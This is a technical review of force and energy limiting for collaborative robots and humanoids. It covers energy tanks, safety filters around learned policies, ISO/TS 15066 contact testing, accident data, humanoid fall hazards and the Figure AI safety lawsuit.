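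They tested the adaptive controller on one arm of TALOS, a humanoid robot from PAL Robotics. In simulation, it kept the arm below 1.5 joules after a sudden change of target, which an ordinary PD controller did not, but the arm took 3.21 seconds to settle instead of 2.09. On the real robot, they set a limit of 0.15 joules and pushed the arm at the shoulder. The ordinary controller reached 0.17 joules, while the adaptive one stayed under the limit. With the adaptive controller, the arm moved two and a half times as far under the push and took 4.30 seconds to return instead of 1.52. This is a fair indication of how much such a limit slows recovery, but one push on one joint, with an ordinary controller that only just exceeded the limit, is weak evidence that the adaptive controller is better at limiting energy on the real robot.

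### Energy tanks

Lachner and colleagues' method needs an accurate model of the arm's inertia, which engineers don't always have. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, give this as a reason to use an energy tank instead. An energy tank is a number in the software that represents the energy the controller may still put into the robot. In its simplest form, it works like this:

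1. The designer sets the tank's initial level E to the most energy that the robot may transfer to a person.
2. In each control cycle, the software multiplies each motor's torque by its joint's speed and adds up the results. The sum is the power P that the command would put into the arm.
3. It subtracts P·Δt from the tank, where Δt is the length of the cycle.
4. If the tank can't cover a command, the software scales the command down or blocks it. Commands that only slow the arm take energy out of it, so the software still allows them.

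An arm that pushes with 20 newtons while moving at 0.2 metres per second uses 4 watts, so it empties a 0.5-joule tank in an eighth of a second.

How much energy the robot's energy tank should hold depends on the type of contact. In ISO's model, a trapped hand can absorb about half a joule in a short blow. If the arm presses the same energy slowly into the hand, the force reaches about 270 newtons, nearly twice the limit for a lasting squeeze. To stay within that limit, the tank can hold only 0.13 joules.

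Such a small tank may run out before the robot finishes its task, because friction and lifting also use energy. Some designs therefore refill the tank with energy that the arm loses to damping, but then the tank's initial level no longer caps the total energy. One design that Zanella and colleagues review also counts the energy of a person's push in the tank, and changes the limit according to which part of the person's body is closest.

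Zanella and colleagues also criticise designers who require the robot's total kinetic energy to stay below what the flesh can absorb. Applying this limit means treating every person as trapped, and would cut the UR10e's speed limit for a free hand by about four fifths.

### Why stability on contact is not safety

Engineers originally used energy tanks to make robots passive. A passive robot never gives out more energy than it had at the start plus what it has received since. Passivity matters because a robot that isn't passive can become unstable on contact, bouncing harder and harder against a stiff surface. A passive robot remains stable against anything else that is passive, even if the engineer knows nothing else about it.

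Zanella and colleagues warn that researchers often mistake passivity for safety. A compressed spring is passive, but it can still injure whoever releases it. Similarly, an energy tank that starts with 1,000 joules makes the robot passive because that energy is finite, but the controller can do almost anything until the tank is empty, including hitting someone with hundreds of joules.

Even a small amount of energy can be dangerous if the robot releases it suddenly. Half a joule released over half a second is a gentle push at 1 watt, but released over 5 milliseconds it is a jerk at 100 watts. Limiting power also gives other protections time to work. At 5 watts, the motors need a tenth of a second to deliver half a joule, which is long enough for a collision detector to respond.

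Designers can limit power by adding damping or by fitting the tank with a "valve" that caps how fast the controller can draw energy. Limiting both power and energy can be difficult. Zanella and colleagues describe a recent tank that strictly limits power but cannot also enforce a chosen upper limit on energy, which makes the tank hard to check against ISO's values.

### Safety filters

A safety filter is a layer of software between the controller and the motors. It takes each command and changes it as little as necessary to keep the robot within a set of safe states. A common way to build one is with a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and reaches zero at the edge of the safe set. The filter chooses the command closest to the original that satisfies

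dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it must fall more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative. The constant γ determines how late the filter starts to intervene.

For an arm that moves along a line with an effective mass m and speed v, h can be the energy it has left before it reaches its limit:

h = K_max − ½·m·v²

A motor force F in the direction of travel makes h fall at a rate of F·v, so the condition becomes

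F·v ≤ γ·(K_max − ½·m·v²)

For an arm with a mass of 5 kilograms, a limit of 0.5 joules and a γ of 10 per second, the filter allows 20 newtons at 0.2 metres per second, when the arm has 0.1 joules of kinetic energy. At 0.4 metres per second, the arm has 0.4 joules and the filter allows 2.5 newtons. The filter would then reduce a command for 20 newtons to 2.5, but pass a command for 2 newtons or for braking unchanged. At about 0.45 metres per second, the arm reaches its limit and the filter blocks any further acceleration.

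This filter does not limit the force of a squeeze. When the arm is motionless, v and the kinetic energy are both zero, so the condition holds for any force. To protect a trapped hand, the designer has to include the energy of the controller's virtual spring in h or cap the force separately.

### A limit around a policy that nobody understands

These calculations don't depend on where the original command came from, so the filter limits commands from a neural network in the same way as commands from a hand-written program. Engineers can therefore bound the arm's energy even when they cannot predict what a learned policy will do.

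*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* builds such a layer, the SARA shield, for any program that controls an arm. In each control cycle, the shield plans one short step towards the policy's goal, followed by braking to a stop. It then calculates everywhere the robot and the person could be during that time, assuming that no part of the person moves faster than 1.6 metres per second. If the two could touch, the shield works out whether the robot could trap the person, and compares the robot's kinetic energy with the limit for that body part and type of contact. The robot takes the step if the plan passes, and otherwise brakes along the last plan that passed.

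The robot starts at rest and takes a step only if the shield has already checked a way to stop afterwards, so a safe stop is always available, whatever the policy does next. The proof assumes that the system can locate the person within a known error, that it has a map of everything the robot could trap them against, and that the person doesn't actively move into a painful contact. The shield deals mainly with the first half-second of contact and leaves any lasting squeeze to a separate reaction.

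Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, tested learned controllers on a working production line. At a factory of the Korean robot maker Neuromeka, a two-armed robot working without a fence inserted cables into electric motors and soldered them. The researchers trained the controllers on less than 20 minutes of data per task. In 5 hours and 10 minutes, the robot finished 108 motors and succeeded in 322 of 324 cable operations.

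The learned controllers chose the movements, but a conventional controller capped the joint speeds and a separate collision detector could stop the arms. A laser sensor scanned the surroundings, and another neural network used the scans to estimate which areas were occupied. If the system detected anything in a zone extending 30 to 60 centimetres beyond the table, the arms slowed to 70 per cent of normal speed. If anything entered the inner zone, they stopped.

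Kim and colleagues used the recorded movements to calculate the arms' highest kinetic energy at the reduced speed, which was 0.295 joules for the right arm and 0.167 joules for the left. They did not measure it in a collision.

| Body region | Energy limit | Right arm, share of limit | Left arm, share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.11 J | 268% | 152% |
| Hand | 0.49 J | 60% | 34% |
| Lower arm | 1.30 J | 23% | 13% |
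| Upper arm | 1.50 J | 20% | 11% |
| Chest | 1.60 J | 18% | 10% |

Both arms exceeded the limit for the face. Kim and colleagues consider contact with the face unlikely because the arms work between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor, below the height of most people's heads. This height offers less protection to a worker who bends over the table to load parts. Slowing the arms to 43 per cent of normal speed, instead of 70 per cent, would bring them within the face limit too.

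The result for the hand also depends on the collision detector and on the arm slowing down in time. If the right arm put all of its 0.295 joules into a trapped hand, the peak force would be about 210 newtons under ISO's model. This is acceptable for a short blow but not for a lasting squeeze, so the detector has to end the contact. Energy grows with the square of speed, so at normal speed the right arm would have about 0.6 joules, more than the limit for a hand. The learned controllers cannot raise the speed limit, but the lower limit applies only if a second neural network detects the person.

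The calculation also assumes contact with a blunt surface, although one of the arms carries a soldering iron.

### Policies that learn to be gentle

A policy can also learn to keep its own force low. In *GentleHumanoid*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot with a force limit that the user can set between 5 and 15 newtons. Earlier humanoid policies mostly learned to follow a planned movement as closely as possible, and resisted any push as a disturbance.

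Lu and colleagues first simulated how a gentle robot would move. In this simplified model, the shoulders, elbows and hands are small masses. A virtual spring and damper pull each one towards its target with a force f_drive, which the model caps at the user's limit τ_safe:

f_limited = min(1, τ_safe / |f_drive|) · f_drive

During training, simulated contacts pushed and pulled the robot's arms. The policy earned a higher reward the more closely the robot's movements and forces matched the model's. The limit changed every five seconds and was one of the policy's inputs, so a single policy learned to work under any limit in the range.

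The researchers then pulled on the real robot's wrist with a force gauge. Moving the arm to a new position took 51 newtons with a policy trained to withstand strong forces, and 25 with one trained without any pushes. With the limit set at 10 newtons, the new policy gave way at about that force in every posture they tried. With the limit at 5 newtons, the robot could hold a balloon. Both of the other policies squeezed the balloon until the robot lost its balance and dropped it.

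These forces are far below ISO's limits, but the limit is enforced less strictly than a filter would enforce it, because nothing in the robot blocks a command that would exceed it. The policy has only learned to avoid such commands, and training added a separate penalty for excessive force only when the force was more than 10 newtons over the limit. On the real robot, the force sometimes went 1 to 3 newtons over. That hardly matters in a hug, but nobody knows how far over it might go in a situation unlike those in training. The tests covered slow pushes, hugs and balloons, but not a fast swing of the arm into someone's head.

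A learned limit and a filter can work together. The policy makes ordinary contact comfortable, and the filter caps the force or energy when the policy fails to.

### When the bound fails

The most common failure is a wrong payload. If an arm picks up 2 kilograms that its model doesn't include, the extra weight affects the collision detector like a 20-newton downward pull on the hand. The robot may stop when nothing has touched it, or the error may cancel out 20 newtons of a real push from below. A filter that calculates kinetic energy from the same model also underestimates it. In the filter example, an extra 2 kilograms would give the arm 0.7 joules of real energy when the filter calculates 0.5, the limit.

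Contact away from the hand is harder to detect. If the shoulder's threshold is 10 newton-metres, a sideways push 80 centimetres from the joint triggers a stop at 12.5 newtons, but one 10 centimetres away must reach 100 newtons. A push directed at the joint's axis produces no torque there. A limit on the arm's total kinetic energy covers a blow from any part of it, but doesn't help detect a squeeze near the shoulder. In GentleHumanoid, the policy received less training with the shoulders because the recorded human movements Lu and colleagues used produced only small forces there.

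Faulty sensors undermine every method in this section. If a filter's speed sensor wrongly reads zero, the filter calculates that the arm has no energy and lets it accelerate. Rated safety functions guard against this with duplicate sensors and self-checks, but research systems often lack them. Kim and colleagues describe their neural safety monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

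A person can also add energy the controller has not allowed for. Saqib and colleagues acknowledge that a hard enough push can overcome their extra damping and take the arm past its limit.

A filter can also keep the robot safe but prevent it from doing its task. If a policy has learned to close a drawer with 20 newtons and the filter allows only 2.5, the drawer stays open, a situation that never occurred in the policy's training. The robot may then repeat the same push indefinitely or do something worse. An energy tank that empties halfway through a task causes the same problem, and if the robot is holding a heavy object, cutting its force may be dangerous.

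Mild limits seem to reduce a robot's performance less. Kim and colleagues' robot kept its success rate of 99.4 per cent on a line where workers repeatedly made it slow down or pause. Slowing the arm changes only when it arrives, whereas capping its force can also change where it goes.

The more general remedy is to train the policy with the limit in place, as Lu and colleagues did by making the limit an input. Zanella and colleagues describe an experiment in which a program trained under an energy tank learned to finish its task within the energy budget. The tank was active from the start, so it could also limit the robot's energy during training, when a policy's movements are least predictable.

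## Testing a force-limited application, and what the limits do not cover

Before a force-limited robot goes into service, someone has to check that the finished installation stays within the limits. ISO's formula is too rough for this. The robot maker cannot run the test in advance because the tool, workpiece, program and surroundings all affect the result. RIA's *Testing Methods for Power & Force Limited Collaborative Applications* (2018), a technical report from the US robot industry association, tells installers not to consider a force-limited robot safe "out of the box".

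### Measuring a contact

The installer first works out which contacts could happen. DGUV lists typical situations, such as a worker reaching in by reflex, leaning over to watch the process, clearing a fault or grabbing at a falling part. If the layout is well prepared, the installer can then measure a few selected contacts. In most installations, the critical contacts are those where the robot could trap a hand or forearm.

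*3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) measured downward impacts from two collaborative arms and found that the force was greater near the robot's base and at lower heights. An installer who tests only at full reach may pass a movement that would fail nearer the base.

The measuring device takes the place of the body part. It has a force sensor on a rigid base, a spring above the sensor, and a layer of rubber on top to imitate soft tissue. A thin film on the rubber records the pressure. The installer chooses the spring to match the stiffness of the body region, for example 25 newtons per millimetre for the chest, 75 for the hand and 150 for the forehead.

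DGUV found that changing the spring made little difference in practice, and accepts the 75-newton spring for every body region if the robot cannot reach the head or neck. *Sicherheit von Kollaborierenden Robotern richtig bewerten* (Zimmermann, 2023), an article from the insurers' research institute, instead recommends testing several stiffnesses, because the robot's controller may react badly to some of them. The choice of measuring device seems to matter less. *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices* (Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont, 2022) compared three devices and found that the peak forces they measured differed by 5 per cent on average.

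The installer fixes the device in place and lets the robot run into it. The installer has to switch off any limit that is not a rated safety function, or assume the worst case. If the ordinary program moves the arm at 0.1 metres per second but the rated speed limit is 0.25, the test has to use 0.25 so that the result still holds if the program goes wrong.

The device records the force at least 1,000 times a second. When a robot traps something, the curve typically has a sharp peak followed by a plateau. The installer compares the peak with the limit for a short blow and the plateau with the limit for a lasting squeeze. For a hand, these limits are 280 and 140 newtons, so a force that peaks at 240 newtons and settles at 120 passes. A force that peaks at 200 newtons and settles at 160 fails because the plateau is too high, even though the peak is lower than in the first case.

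For a bump in free space, only the maximum counts. DGUV holds the device in place for this test as well, to make the results repeatable. Holding it still probably overstates the force on a light body part such as a free hand, which would move away.

RIA's test method leaves out forces caused by the person's own movement, so a robot can pass and still exceed the force limit when someone walks into it. Under ISO's model, a UR10e moving at its chest-contact speed limit of 0.54 metres per second would exert about 1,100 newtons on someone walking into it at 1.6 metres per second, which is four times the force limit. People rarely walk chest-first into a robot at full pace.

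### Passing, failing and testing again

An installation fails the test if either the force or the pressure is too high. The installer then usually lowers the robot's force limit and speed. If the pressure is still too high, the design needs changes such as larger surfaces, padding or a softer gripper. Pressure is usually the harder limit to meet because tools and workpieces have edges. *Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration* (Umbreit, 2019), a talk by a specialist at one of the German insurers, lists the common faults as shearing edges, unsuitable grippers and too much speed where the robot can trap someone.

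A pass applies only to the setup that the installer tested. Suppose a UR10e passes at 0.26 metres per second with nothing in its gripper, and later carries a 10-kilogram load at the same speed. Under ISO's model, the peak force on a trapped hand rises from 280 to about 360 newtons. Umbreit tells companies to measure again after every conversion, program change or software update. DGUV also lists repairs, crashes and worn joints or brakes as reasons to measure again, and recommends yearly inspections. RIA's report also covers testing periodically and after modifications and repairs.

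This is a lot of work for a robot whose main attraction is how quickly a company can give it a new task. Zimmermann describes a free web tool, the Cobot-Planer, that can reduce the work by estimating permitted speeds during planning, so that the measurement needs fewer rounds of correction. Certification is voluntary in Germany, according to Umbreit, so a company that skips a retest may not find out that its robot now exceeds the limits.

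### A gentle robot holding a knife

At a robot safety conference, Roberta Nelson Shea gave the example of a robot that is weak enough to be harmless, or limits its force reliably, but handles a knife. She considered this an unacceptable collaborative application and said the robot needs proper guarding (Control Design, *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, 2016).

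A knife can injure with very little force. If an arm presses with 5 newtons, about the weight of half a litre of water, on a blade edge 1 centimetre long and 0.02 millimetres wide, the pressure is 2,500 newtons per square centimetre. That is more than eight times ISO's highest limit for a lasting squeeze. The limits come from tests with a blunt plunger, so they were not meant for cutting. Zimmermann writes that pointed, sharp and cutting shapes are banned outright in these applications because they can pierce the skin at low force.

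Lowering the force limit further does not solve the problem, because a robot that presses hard enough to cut meat also presses hard enough to cut a hand. The company has to cover the blade or keep people away from it, with a fence or with a sensor that stops the robot in time. The same applies if the robot only carries the sharp object. Automate UK (2018) describes a proposal at a consumer goods manufacturer to have a collaborative robot load razor blades into a machine. The arm could probably have done it, but it would have held a stack of several thousand blades.

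Other loads are dangerous because they are hot or corrosive. A burn gets worse the longer contact lasts, so an arm that stops with a hot part against a trapped hand can burn it badly while the force stays well within the limit. An arm that nudges an open container of acid can injure someone it never touches.

Force limiting covers only one of the load's hazards, its weight, and only partly. The test can measure how much harder a heavier load makes a blow, but it does not cover dropped loads. DGUV considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for force-limited work because their inertia usually makes the contact exceed the limits.

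### A push at the top of a staircase

A robot can also injure someone by pushing them into a more dangerous place. Suppose a 75-kilogram person is standing at the top of a staircase with their back to the stairs and their weight about 10 centimetres in front of their heels. A steady push on the chest, 1.3 metres above the floor, starts to tip them backwards at about 57 newtons, while ISO allows 140 newtons for a lasting push on the chest. On a level floor the person would step back and probably be fine, but here they could fall down the stairs because there is no floor behind them.

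A force limit restricts only the energy that the robot puts into the contact, and a small push can expose a person to far more energy from another source. The UR10e carries about 2.2 joules when it moves at its speed limit for the chest, but if its push makes a person fall 2 metres, gravity supplies about 1,500 joules. A push towards a saw or into the path of a forklift is dangerous for the same reason.

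DGUV requires that the robot not knock the operator over, but gives no figure for how hard it may push. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications — Test methods for measuring forces and pressures* (2023) excludes falls from its scope, along with electrical and chemical hazards. The measuring device is fixed in place, so the contact test doesn't show whether a push would make someone fall, and a robot beside an open staircase can pass. The installer has to identify the staircase in the risk assessment and move the robot or put up a railing.

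### What the limits cost in speed

Zimmermann reports that light robots can reach about 0.4 metres per second in blunt contact with the hand or arm. Heavier robots and sharper edges lower this speed. The effect on output depends on how much of the job is movement.

In the table's simple example, the arm makes two 80-centimetre movements for each part and spends 3 seconds gripping and releasing it. The example leaves out the time spent speeding up and slowing down. The two UR10e speeds are the arm's limits for hitting the chest of someone who is free to move back and for a lasting squeeze of a trapped hand.

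| Speed of the arm | Time per part | Parts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s, no contact allowed | 4.6 s | 783 |
| 0.54 m/s, slowing to 0.13 m/s for the last 5 cm of each movement | 6.5 s | 550 |
| 0.4 m/s throughout | 7.0 s | 514 |
| 0.13 m/s throughout | 15.3 s | 235 |

An installer who applies the strictest limit everywhere loses 70 per cent of the output. Slowing the arm only where it could trap a hand reduces the loss to 30 per cent, but the installer must identify those places correctly. Because ISO's formula errs in both directions, *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* proposes using a limited number of measurements to find the best place and speed for a task.

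Combining force limits with distance monitoring can recover some of the lost time. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) tested the two methods separately and together in a mock collaborative task. The arm performed best when it ran at full speed until a person came close, then slowed to a force-limited speed, and stopped only when the person's head came too near. The combination needs sensors and space, though, and Umbreit notes that most factories lack the safety distances that distance monitoring requires.

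### How many work without guards

Many robots sold as collaborative rarely touch anyone. *What are cobots?*, from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), describes most collaborative applications as either coexistence, where the person and robot have separate workspaces without a fence, or sequential work, where they take turns in a shared space. In *Cobots*, a talk for a German insurer of food companies, Schmitt (2024) describes the same pattern among the insurer's members, whose robots mostly pack or stack products under 8 kilograms.

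Fraunhofer IPA's *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* surveyed 203 automation professionals in Europe. More than 40 per cent reported using laser scanners, light curtains or limits on the robot's axes and workspace to reduce risk, and fewer than 5 per cent mentioned robot skin. These are shares of respondents, so they don't show what proportion of force-limited robots work behind a scanner or fence, and no reliable count seems to exist. Quality Magazine's *The fine line between industrial and collaborative robots* says that a large share of collaborative robots work away from people, while many large industrial robots work near people using scanners. It adds that the statistics count only robots advertised as collaborative.

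Leaving out the fence also takes engineering time. Fraunhofer IPA found that fenceless applications can account for over 20 per cent of the engineering effort in large companies, mainly because of the work needed to assess and reduce risks.

### The accident record

If force limiting works, collaborative robots should cause fewer or less severe injuries than conventional robots in the same situations. The available accident data can't show whether they do.

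The largest set comes from the United States. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims for injuries involving robots. They classed 76 per cent of these as collaborative, but they applied that label to tasks such as assembly, material handling and welding, whether or not the robot limited its force. The IFR estimates that only 4 per cent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2017 were collaborative, so most of the Ohio claims probably involved conventional machines.

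The number of claims fell by 51 per cent over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped, but they had no reliable employee numbers, so they could not calculate injury rates. At least 19 per cent of the claims involved a robot with no power, and 21 per cent came from overexertion, such as lifting parts. Neither a force limit nor a stop would have prevented most of these. Falls, slips and trips made up 11 per cent of claims but 30 per cent of costs, although the study doesn't show how many began with a push from a robot.

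Other records describe more serious accidents. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in US reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) analysed 369 accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019. The robot caught or crushed someone in 52 per cent of them and struck someone in another 36 per cent. Umbreit's German figures cover 52 severe accidents from 2009 to 2016, of which 77 per cent happened during production or while someone dealt with a fault.

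Most of these injuries are the kind that force limiting is meant to prevent, so there is reason to expect it to help. However, none of the figures separates force-limited robots from other robots. Claims Journal (2019) reports that NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research, complained that injury records have no standard codes for robots.

Even with better codes, injury counts would not account for exposure, the time people spend within a robot's reach. A person may be within reach of a fenced robot for ten minutes a week, during maintenance, and work beside a collaborative one all day. If both robots caused one injury a year, the collaborative robot would be far safer per hour of exposure. Nobody appears to have recorded those hours. The records also omit most of the mild contacts that force limiting allows, because workers have no reason to report a harmless bump.

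### Which failures stay harmless

Contact measurements and the experiments on volunteers are therefore the best evidence that a failure stays harmless, but they support only a fairly narrow claim. If a robot's ordinary program sends the arm to the wrong place, a healthy adult who gets a blunt knock or squeeze may feel pain but is unlikely to suffer a serious injury. This holds only if the installer has tested that kind of contact with the current tool, load and speed limit.

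If the limit isn't built into the arm's construction, the contact test relies on rated safety functions working, so the safety claim is weaker if one of them fails. Even an arm that stays within every force limit can cause a serious injury when the robot is holding a knife or standing beside a staircase.

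## Why humanoids strain the force limits: payload, weight and falls

Most of the robots described so far are arms fixed to a base. A humanoid, which has a head, two arms and usually two legs, has to handle heavier things, moves its whole weight, and can fall over. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a forecast that companies will ship around 82,000 humanoids in 2026, up from about 2,500 in 2024. Committees are still developing international safety standards for humanoids, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026). Until those exist, ISO's contact limits are the obvious benchmark, although they are meant for healthy adults in factories.

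### What the work needs

Digit 5, a humanoid that Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, can carry about 50 pounds (22.7 kilograms), according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The previous model carried about 35 pounds. Holding 22.7 kilograms still takes 223 newtons, or 111 newtons per hand if both hands share the load equally. That is below the 140 newtons ISO allows for a lasting push on the chest, but accelerating the load upward at 2.5 metres per second squared brings each hand to that limit.

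This assumes that the hands are underneath the load. If the robot instead holds a smooth box between its palms, friction has to carry the weight. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each palm can support a weight equal to half the force it presses with, so each has to press inwards with 223 newtons.

The arm can press down even harder. The 5-kilogram arm from the earlier spring example could press with about 160 newtons if it were strong enough for this load and no spring carried its weight.

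The table compares some tasks. The door is a made-up example. Pushing it takes 60 newtons at the handle, which is 90 centimetres from the hinges, and 180 newtons at 30 centimetres.

| Task | Force per hand or arm |
|---|---|
| Hold 22.7 kg from below with two hands | 111 N |
| Hold 22.7 kg between two palms | 223 N |
| Push the door at the handle with one hand | 60 N |
| Push the door near the hinges with one hand | 180 N |
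| Take half the weight of a 75 kg person with two arms | 184 N |
| Lift a 75 kg person with two arms | 368 N |

Lifting a person is a special case because the contact is intended. A robot that lifted someone with one arm behind the back and the other under the thighs would exceed ISO's limits for a lasting squeeze, which are 210 newtons for the back and 220 for the thighs. It would stay within both if it took only half the person's weight, as it might when helping someone stand up. Nurses routinely exceed these forces without hurting anyone because they spread the load over a large area and the patient expects it. ISO's force limits are for unintended contact, so care robots would need different ones.

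The arms must be able to exert the forces in the table, but they don't have to use them in every contact. A limit built into the arm, however, applies equally to a box and to someone's chest. A designer can't make the arm too weak to hurt the chest without also making it too weak for many boxes, so any distinction between the two has to come from sensors and software.

### Walking into someone

When a humanoid walks, its whole body moves towards whoever is in the way. Under ISO's collision model, a 65-kilogram robot treated as a single solid mass must be moving at no more than 0.36 metres per second when it hits the chest of someone who is free to move. With a 22.7-kilogram load, the limit falls only to 0.34, because the force levels off once the robot is much heavier than the body part. If the person has their back to a wall, the limit is 0.22 metres per second without the load and 0.19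 with it.

The standard uses 1.6 metres per second as a person's walking speed, and a humanoid that relied on force limits while walking would move at about a fifth of that. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because a real robot's joints yield a little and its arms may touch the person first. Even so, a humanoid that has to walk at a useful speed needs to avoid contact with people, much as a fast industrial arm does.

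### How much of a fall reaches a person

A standing robot has potential energy because of its height, even if its motors add none. A 65-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor has 65 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 574 joules. That is about 360 times the roughly 1.6 joules that the contact model allows a person's chest to absorb.

Only part of this energy would reach a person. The floor and the robot's own joints and shell absorb much of it, and the centre of mass never falls all the way to the floor. Treating the robot as a rigid, uniform pole 1.8 metres tall that topples about its feet gives a rough idea of the person's share. When the pole has tipped by 30 degrees, the robot's upper body, at a point 1.5 metres along the pole, hits someone 75 centimetres away.

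1. The centre of mass has dropped 12 centimetres, which has released 77 joules.
2. The point of contact is moving at 2.2 metres per second.
3. The effective mass at that point is 31 kilograms, because part of the pole's mass is near the pivot and hardly moves.
4. With 40 kilograms for the person's chest, the reduced mass is 17.5 kilograms. The collision puts about 43 joules into the flesh, and the force peaks at about 1,470 newtons.

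So less than a tenth of the original energy reaches the chest, but that is still about 27 times what the model allows, and the force is five times the limit. These numbers are only a rough guide, because ISO's model is for much gentler contact, and using it here implies that the chest compresses by 6 centimetres. A robot whose knees buckle would also fall differently from a pole.

The robot may end up lying on the person, which could be worse than the first blow. If a 65-kilogram robot rests half its weight on someone's chest, it presses with about 320 newtons, more than twice the limit. The person may also hit the floor. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes crash-dummy tests with service robots and personal mobility devices, in which researchers predicted severe head injuries from the fall after the first impact.

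### Padding and learning to fall

Padding can in principle absorb the energy of a fall, but few robots could carry enough of it and still work. In the toppling example, even an ideal pad that pushed back with a constant 280 newtons would have to compress by about 15 centimetres.

In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a much thinner material that is soft in normal use and stiffens on impact. When they dropped a 5-kilogram weight from 1 metre, a 12-millimetre layer cut the peak force from 86.8 kilonewtons to 11.2. They then simulated 1,300 falls to find where a humanoid hits the ground, and padded those places on PM01, a 42-kilogram robot from the Chinese company EngineAI. The padded robot got up from more than thirty hard falls, whereas it broke after one or two without padding.

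The padding clearly protects the robot, but the evidence that it protects people is weaker. When Wang and colleagues pushed the robot over onto pressure film, the padding reduced the highest pressure on the floor from 12,280 to 7,160 newtons per square centimetre. A chest would yield more than a floor does, so these figures are a poor guide to the pressure on a person. Their test in which the robot's arm hit a punching bag is a better comparison. The padding lowered the peak pressure from 1,940 to 800 newtons per square centimetre, still well over ISO's limits of 240 to 340 for a short blow to the chest. The area above 250 newtons per square centimetre shrank from 3.7 to 1.0 square centimetres. Wang and colleagues did not test the padding on people or crash-test dummies.

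Other researchers train robots to fall more gently. The policy in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learned to brace its arms in a triangle, spread its legs to lower its body, and keep its head and torso off the ground. *Robot Crash Course* (2025) also lets the policy learn its own movements instead of following a fixed routine such as bending the knees and stretching out the arms.

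These methods mainly protect expensive hardware. In *SafeFall* (2025), the robot switches to a special controller once it can no longer save itself, and the main training penalty is for contact forces on the robot's own parts. This penalty weights the most sensitive parts at 1,000 and the others at 1 or less. A penalty like this has no term for bystanders, and it could favour landing on a person because a person is softer than the floor. A robot that throws out its arms and legs also covers a larger area. Researchers could add a penalty for falling towards people, but the robot would then need to detect where people are during the second or so that a fall takes.

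Preventing the fall helps people more directly. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) trains a single policy that has the robot catch its balance, soften the impact if it falls anyway, and get up again.

### Light and soft or heavy and strong

Designers disagree about how strong and heavy a humanoid should be. NEO, which 1X sells as a home robot, weighs 30 kilograms and has tendon-driven joints and a soft polymer body. The production version of Atlas, which Boston Dynamics builds for factories, weighs 90 kilograms. The table uses the maximum lift each company advertised at launch and assumes for simplicity that both robots have their centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor.

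| Robot | Mass | Maximum lift | Force per hand at that lift | Energy available in a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | 30 kg | 70 kg | 343 N | 265 J |
| Atlas | 90 kg | 50 kg | 245 N | 795 J |

NEO is the safer robot to have fall on you, and its light, soft arms should make its blows milder. But it is not the weaker robot, at least according to its specifications. A robot that can lift 70 kilograms is strong enough to injure a trapped person, and a soft surface does little to protect against a sustained squeeze. Half of NEO's weight, about 147 newtons, is also slightly more force than ISO allows on a chest.

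The force the hands would exert on a person depends on how fast they move and whether the controller detects the person and lets the hands give way, so neither lift shows how large that force would be.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

A lawsuit has made public one account of measured impact forces. Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the Californian company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says Figure fired him that September, days after he gave executives detailed written warnings about its robots.

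*'Skull-Cracking Force'* reports that, according to the complaint, the company's Figure 02 robot produced forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold in impact tests. Robotics & Automation News (2025) puts them at more than double the force needed to break an adult's skull. The published accounts don't give the force in newtons, the robot's speed or the kind of target, all of which matter. If the pain threshold is ISO's 130 newtons for the skull, 20 times that is 2,600 newtons. Under ISO's model, an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms would exert this force on a trapped forehead at about 3.4 metres per second. That is fast for handling objects, but the claim is physically plausible.

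Gruendel also describes a malfunctioning robot that gashed a steel refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee. The gash was a quarter of an inch deep according to *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025), and three quarters of an inch according to Robotics & Automation News. Another time, he says, a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a summary by the law firm DDG, adds that Figure allegedly had no formal system for reporting such incidents and allegedly removed a safety feature because of its appearance.

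Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that it will disprove the allegations in court. No court had tested any of the claims at trial by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

A trial may not settle how hard the robot can hit. Gruendel is suing over his dismissal, and one of the California laws he relies on protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation. The court could therefore rule for or against him without deciding whether the robot was dangerous.

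### Other incidents

There is little public information about other incidents. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collected 126 events involving humanoids and people from 48 papers, 15 industrial reports and 63 online videos. The most common hazard was a robot falling onto a person, in 18 events (14 per cent). The robot's arm or torso struck someone in 15, a handover pinched or crushed someone in 12, and a swinging leg made contact in 10.

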